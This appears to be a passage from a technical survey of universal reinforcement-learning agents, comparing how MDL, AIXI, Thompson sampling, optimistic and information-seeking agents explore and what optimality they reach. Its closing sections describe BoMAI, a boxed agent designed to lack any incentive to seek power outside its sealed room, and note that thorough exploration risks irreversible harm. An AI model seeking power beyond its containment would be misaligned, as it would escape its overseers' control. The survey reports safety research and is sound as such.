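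Leike and Hutter do not discuss the MDL agent, but their construction also works for it, and a much smaller bias is enough. Given any reference machine, we can build a new one that reads programs differently. If a program begins with 10, the new machine runs the rest unchanged. If it begins with 0, the new machine runs a punishing version of the environment that the rest describes. This version gives the same percepts while the agent follows π, and a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The new machine is still universal, and programs translated from the old one become only two bits longer.

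Every environment that does not already punish departures from π now has a punishing version that is at least one bit simpler. The two versions fit the data equally well while the agent follows π, so the MDL agent always selects a punishing environment under either rule. It then follows π for as long as the selected environment predicts any reward from doing so.

A one-bit advantage has the same effect on the MDL agent as a hundred-bit one, but it has less effect on AIXI. It gives the punishing version twice the weight of the original, so leaving π can still be worth up to ⅓, and AIXI will leave if it expects little from π and enough from something else. Leike and Hutter's construction needs a bias of about seven bits to keep AIXI following π at ε = 0.01.

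## What would make it optimal in the long run?

The MDL agent gets stuck because it never tests an action that its chosen environment underrates. One remedy keeps the rule for choosing an environment but makes the agent sometimes explore. Another changes the rule so that the agent also chooses environments it would otherwise neglect.

### Bursts of random actions

Lattimore and Hutter took the first approach with their 2011 policy, which follows the first environment on its list that fits the history. But at each step n, it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n. The burst lasts log n steps, and at each of them the agent picks one of its two actions at random with equal probability. If the list is ordered from simple to complex, this policy is the MDL agent under the simplest-unfalsified rule, with exploration bursts added.

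The bursts become rare but never stop, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite. With natural logarithms, the policy on average starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps and spends about a hundred of those steps exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter prove by contradiction (Theorem 11) that, under geometric discounting, this policy is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

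1. The agent's choice settles on some environment ν, as it does in any deterministic class, and the history never refutes ν.
2. Suppose that the average gap left by ν's optimal policy does not go to zero but keeps returning to about ε. Steps with a gap of at least ε/4 are then so common that, with probability 1, infinitely many bursts start at one of them.
3. At such a step, the best policy in the true environment is worth at least ε/4 more than ν's. Rewards beyond an effective horizon of h steps are too small to account for the difference. Following the better policy up to that horizon must therefore produce a percept that ν rules out.
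4. Random actions match the better policy for the required h + 1 steps with probability 2^(−h−1). Under geometric discounting h is fixed while the bursts grow, so eventually every burst is long enough. With infinitely many attempts, one succeeds with probability 1.
5. That success refutes ν, which contradicts the first step. The average gap of ν's policy therefore goes to zero. Since the bursts take up a vanishing share of the agent's time, its own average gap goes to zero too.

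The order of the list plays no part in this argument, so the guarantee owes nothing to simplicity.

In the worst case, the policy is also extremely slow. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.4, the horizon h is 22 steps, and the proof guarantees only a 2^(−23) chance, or one in 8.4 million, that a burst exposes a wrong model. The number of bursts grows like the logarithm of time, so making 8.4 million of them takes, on average, a number of steps about 3.6 million digits long. Easy problems go much faster. In the stay-or-try example, one random action is enough, and the agent has a probability of at least 0.94 of trying within its first 100 steps.

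The theorem does not extend to noisy environments if the agent keeps the same rule for choosing a model. On the slot machine described earlier, no sequence of payouts rules out the simpler environment, so the agent would go back to the worse arm after every burst. Lattimore and Hutter thought that a modified policy could handle noise but left this as an open problem.

### Limits on every agent

The same paper proves three limits in its Theorem 8. The first, mentioned earlier, is that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, read it as ruling out any lasting gap below ¼, but the printed proof supports only ⅛. In one environment, the agent loses at least ⅛ each time it explores for a long time. An agent that gives up such explorations loses at least ¼ in another environment.

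The second limit is that no computable deterministic policy meets even the weak criterion. Given such a policy, one can write an environment that computes the agent's next action and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other, so the agent always receives 0 when it could have received 1. This argument does not apply to Lattimore and Hutter's policy, because finding the first consistent environment is not computable.

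The third limit concerns far-sighted agents. For the discount function γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy, computable or not, meets the weak criterion. Under this function, half the weight remaining at step t lies beyond step 2t, and in some environments the agent can reach the reward only by exploring from step t to step 2t. If the agent loses ¼ per step while exploring, each such period lowers its average value at step 2t by at least 1/64, however late it comes. If the agent stops exploring this way, it loses at least ⅛ in an environment that changes afterwards.

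Leike stresses that the limits on strong optimality and on far-sighted agents hold only for deterministic policies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) explain in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that randomness lets an agent explore infinitely often while its chance of exploring at any given step goes to zero, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t. Because value is an expectation over the agent's future random choices, a small chance of exploring reduces it only slightly.

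Cohen and colleagues extend the computability limit on strong optimality to random policies. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random numbers could achieve weak optimality.

### Drawing an environment at random

Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 proposal by William Thompson for slot-machine problems. It draws an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights, whereas the MDL agent under the penalised rule with λ = 1 acts on the most probable environment. In Leike's version, the agent follows the optimal policy for the drawn environment for one effective horizon and then draws again. The tolerance that defines the horizon shrinks towards zero over time.

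Leike proved that the Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of stochastic environments that contains the true one, under any discount function. Intuitively, if the agent draws an environment that predicts more reward than the true one can give, it follows that environment's policy, receives less than predicted, and so gains evidence against it. An environment that predicts too little reward is a bigger problem, because following its policy may never produce evidence against it. This is how the MDL agent gets stuck. But Thompson sampling also keeps drawing environments whose policies work well in the true environment, and these policies bring rewards that the pessimistic environment did not predict.

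This reasoning is easy to make exact when there is no noise. In noisy environments, a lower reward than expected may be bad luck, so Leike's proof instead shows that the environments which keep substantial posterior weight come to predict the same results from the agent's behaviour. Since the agent has a real chance of following each of these environments' optimal policies, their predictions for those policies must converge too.

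In the stay-or-try example, the true environment has a posterior weight of 0.2, so the agent needs five draws on average to select it and try. At γ = 0.5, where the Bayesian agent stays forever, a horizon with a one per cent tolerance is seven steps, so the four wrong draws before that add up to about 28 steps of staying. A preference for simplicity no longer prevents the discovery, but it can still delay it greatly. If the true environment is b bits more complex than its only rival, the agent needs 1 + 2^b draws on average, which is 1,025 draws for ten bits.

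Following one environment for a whole horizon matters when exploration is rewarded only after a delay. In the earlier example with two buttons, the second button may start to give reward only after 69 unrewarded presses. A Thompson sampling agent that draws such an environment makes all the presses needed, once its horizon is long enough. If that environment is the true one, its weight never falls below its prior weight, so the agent will draw it again and again until it finds the reward.

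The same commitment prevents strong optimality. In Leike's counterexample, a safe action gives a reward of ½, while exploring takes two unrewarded steps and never yields a reward in the true environment. After the first step, the agent should turn back, but it is still following the environment it sampled, so it takes the second step and loses at least (γ − γ²)/2, which is 0.045 at γ = 0.9. This happens infinitely often with probability 1. Leike expects that resampling at every step could give strong optimality under strong assumptions about discounting, but considers it very inefficient.

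Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean and explicitly left open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal. The later 2017 survey by Aslanides and colleagues and 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues both inaccurately call it weakly asymptotically optimal.

An agent that is optimal in the long run can also lose a lot of reward in the short run. Leike describes a class of n slot machines, each with n + 1 arms. The first arm always gives a reward slightly below 1, one other arm gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose n is 100, the first arm gives 0.95 and γ is 0.9. The Bayesian agent always pulls the first arm and loses 5 units of reward over 100 steps. Thompson sampling tests about 50 arms on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 units.

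Experiments support this. Aslanides and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with their approximation of AIXI in the 10 × 10 maze with a payout probability of 0.75. Thompson sampling earned less on average over 50 runs, and its results varied widely. They give two reasons. First, the agent samples a guess about which tile gives the reward, walks there and waits for a full planning horizon, although a few visits without a reward would usually be enough evidence that the guess is wrong. Second, if the tile is more than six steps away, the planner's search does not reach the reward, so the agent does nothing useful.

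When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps, the difference shrank, because planning in one environment takes less computation than planning in a mixture. Leike's theorem assumes perfect planning over the full effective horizon, which is hundreds of steps at the survey's discount rate, so the runs do not conflict with it. They show, however, that the theorem is a poor guide to performance in software with a short horizon.

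### Choosing the most promising environment

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) replaces simplicity with optimism as the criterion for choosing an environment. Among all environments consistent with the history, the agent acts on the one that allows the highest value, and it keeps that environment until a percept contradicts it. In the stay-or-try example, it starts with the true environment, which allows a value of 1 rather than ½, so it tries at the first step.

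In a finite class of deterministic environments, this agent is exactly optimal from some step onwards. It can rule out only finitely many environments, so it eventually keeps one for good. From then on, it receives all the reward it expects from that environment, which is at least the maximum possible in the true environment, so it acts optimally even if its model is false.

Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps on which the agent's loss exceeds a given level. For 100 environments, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated loss of one per cent of the maximum value, the bound is about 4,600 steps. The bound exists because the class is finite and every serious error comes shortly before the agent rules out an environment.

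For noisy environments, the agent discards any environment whose likelihood falls below a fraction z of the highest likelihood. With 100 environments and z = 0.0001, the gap eventually falls below any given tolerance and stays there with probability at least 0.99. The remaining one per cent allows for an unlucky run that makes the agent discard the true environment.

Sunehag and Hutter extend their results to compact classes, which are infinite but can be approximated by finite ones. In other infinite classes, optimism can fail badly. Suppose that in the two-button example the second button never gives a reward. Each unrewarded press refutes some environments, but there is always another in which the button starts to work one press later. The optimistic agent would press it forever and get no reward, whereas the MDL agent would eventually settle for the safe reward of ¼.

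### Exploring where there is something to learn

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds directed exploration to AIXI. The agent calculates how much information about the environment it could expect to gain within an effective horizon. If the amount exceeds a threshold that falls slowly to zero, the agent follows the most informative policy for that horizon. Otherwise it follows AIXI's policy for one step. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in stochastic environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Leike's result for Thompson sampling does not require this condition.

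The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner of Cohen and colleagues achieves strong optimality. It acts like AIXI most of the time, but at every step it has some chance of taking an action from an "expedition", a plan of m steps that maximises expected information. The chance is proportional to the expected information, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)). Because the agent must choose at every step whether to continue an expedition, it avoids the losses that prevent Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal.

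The proof relies on the agent's initial uncertainty being finite, which Cohen and colleagues ensure by giving complex environments slightly less weight than 2^(−K). The agent can therefore gain only a finite amount of information, so its chance of exploring goes to zero. This can happen only if the agent no longer expects to learn much from any expedition, whatever its length. By then, it can predict the results of every course of action over any fixed number of steps, including courses it doesn't take, so its choice is close to optimal.

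The theorem covers all computable stochastic environments if the effective horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. The lack of commitment makes long expeditions very rare. The agent follows a three-step expedition with probability at most 1/36 at each step, so its chance of deliberately completing one is at most 1 in 46,656. In Cohen and colleagues' maze experiments, the agent did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp on a 10 × 10 grid. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and outperformed Thompson sampling.

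In recent work, Kim and Lee accept a small permanent loss instead. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its own discounted return for each action without modelling the environment. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a fixed probability it acts at random. For any ε above zero, they can set the agent's parameters so that the gap eventually stays within ε of zero with probability 1. The result assumes that the true distribution of returns is among the agent's hypotheses. This is a demanding condition because the distribution depends on the agent's own behaviour.

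Thorough exploration is risky in any world where some harm is irreversible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often, unless the environment guarantees it near-maximal rewards forever. Every conceivable event then eventually happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

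Leike shows that optimality in mean implies a stronger result under two conditions. If the effect of past mistakes on future reward fades over time and the discount function meets some mild requirements, the agent's average regret per step goes to zero. Regret is the total undiscounted reward that an agent loses relative to following the best policy from the first step. Under geometric discounting, the assumption about past mistakes is very strong, because the horizon does not grow and the environment must allow ever faster recovery.

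### A single model and a human mentor

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) introduce a later agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. It combines the MDL agent's way of choosing a model with safer exploration, and they designed it to have no incentive to seek power outside the sealed room where it runs. At the start of each fixed-length episode, BoMAI selects the environment with the largest posterior weight and plans to maximise reward for that episode alone. Its selection rule is the penalised rule with λ = 1, except that it uses its own prior and keeps its choice for the whole episode. Keeping the same model for an episode prevents it from failing by switching models at every step, as the MDL agent can.

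BoMAI relies on a human mentor for exploration, who chooses all the actions in some episodes. The probability of such an episode is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of 1. This probability goes to zero, which can happen only if BoMAI comes to predict the results of the mentor's policy accurately. The selected model then cannot keep underestimating that policy's reward. BoMAI's own policy is the best one under the selected model, so in the limit it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

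This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality. If the mentor in the stay-or-try example always stayed, BoMAI could stay forever and still satisfy the theorem. In exchange, BoMAI does not have to try everything. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) adds that users who are satisfied with BoMAI's performance can dismiss the mentor, but then lose any guarantee of further improvement.

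The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also has a mentor, but it considers several models. It adds environments in order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds a number β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those environments. In the earlier example of a bold and a cautious policy, the posterior weights were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With β below 0.4, the agent would keep only the first environment and choose the bold policy, as the MDL agent does. With β = 0.6, it would keep two environments and choose the cautious policy, because the bold one is worth nothing in the second.
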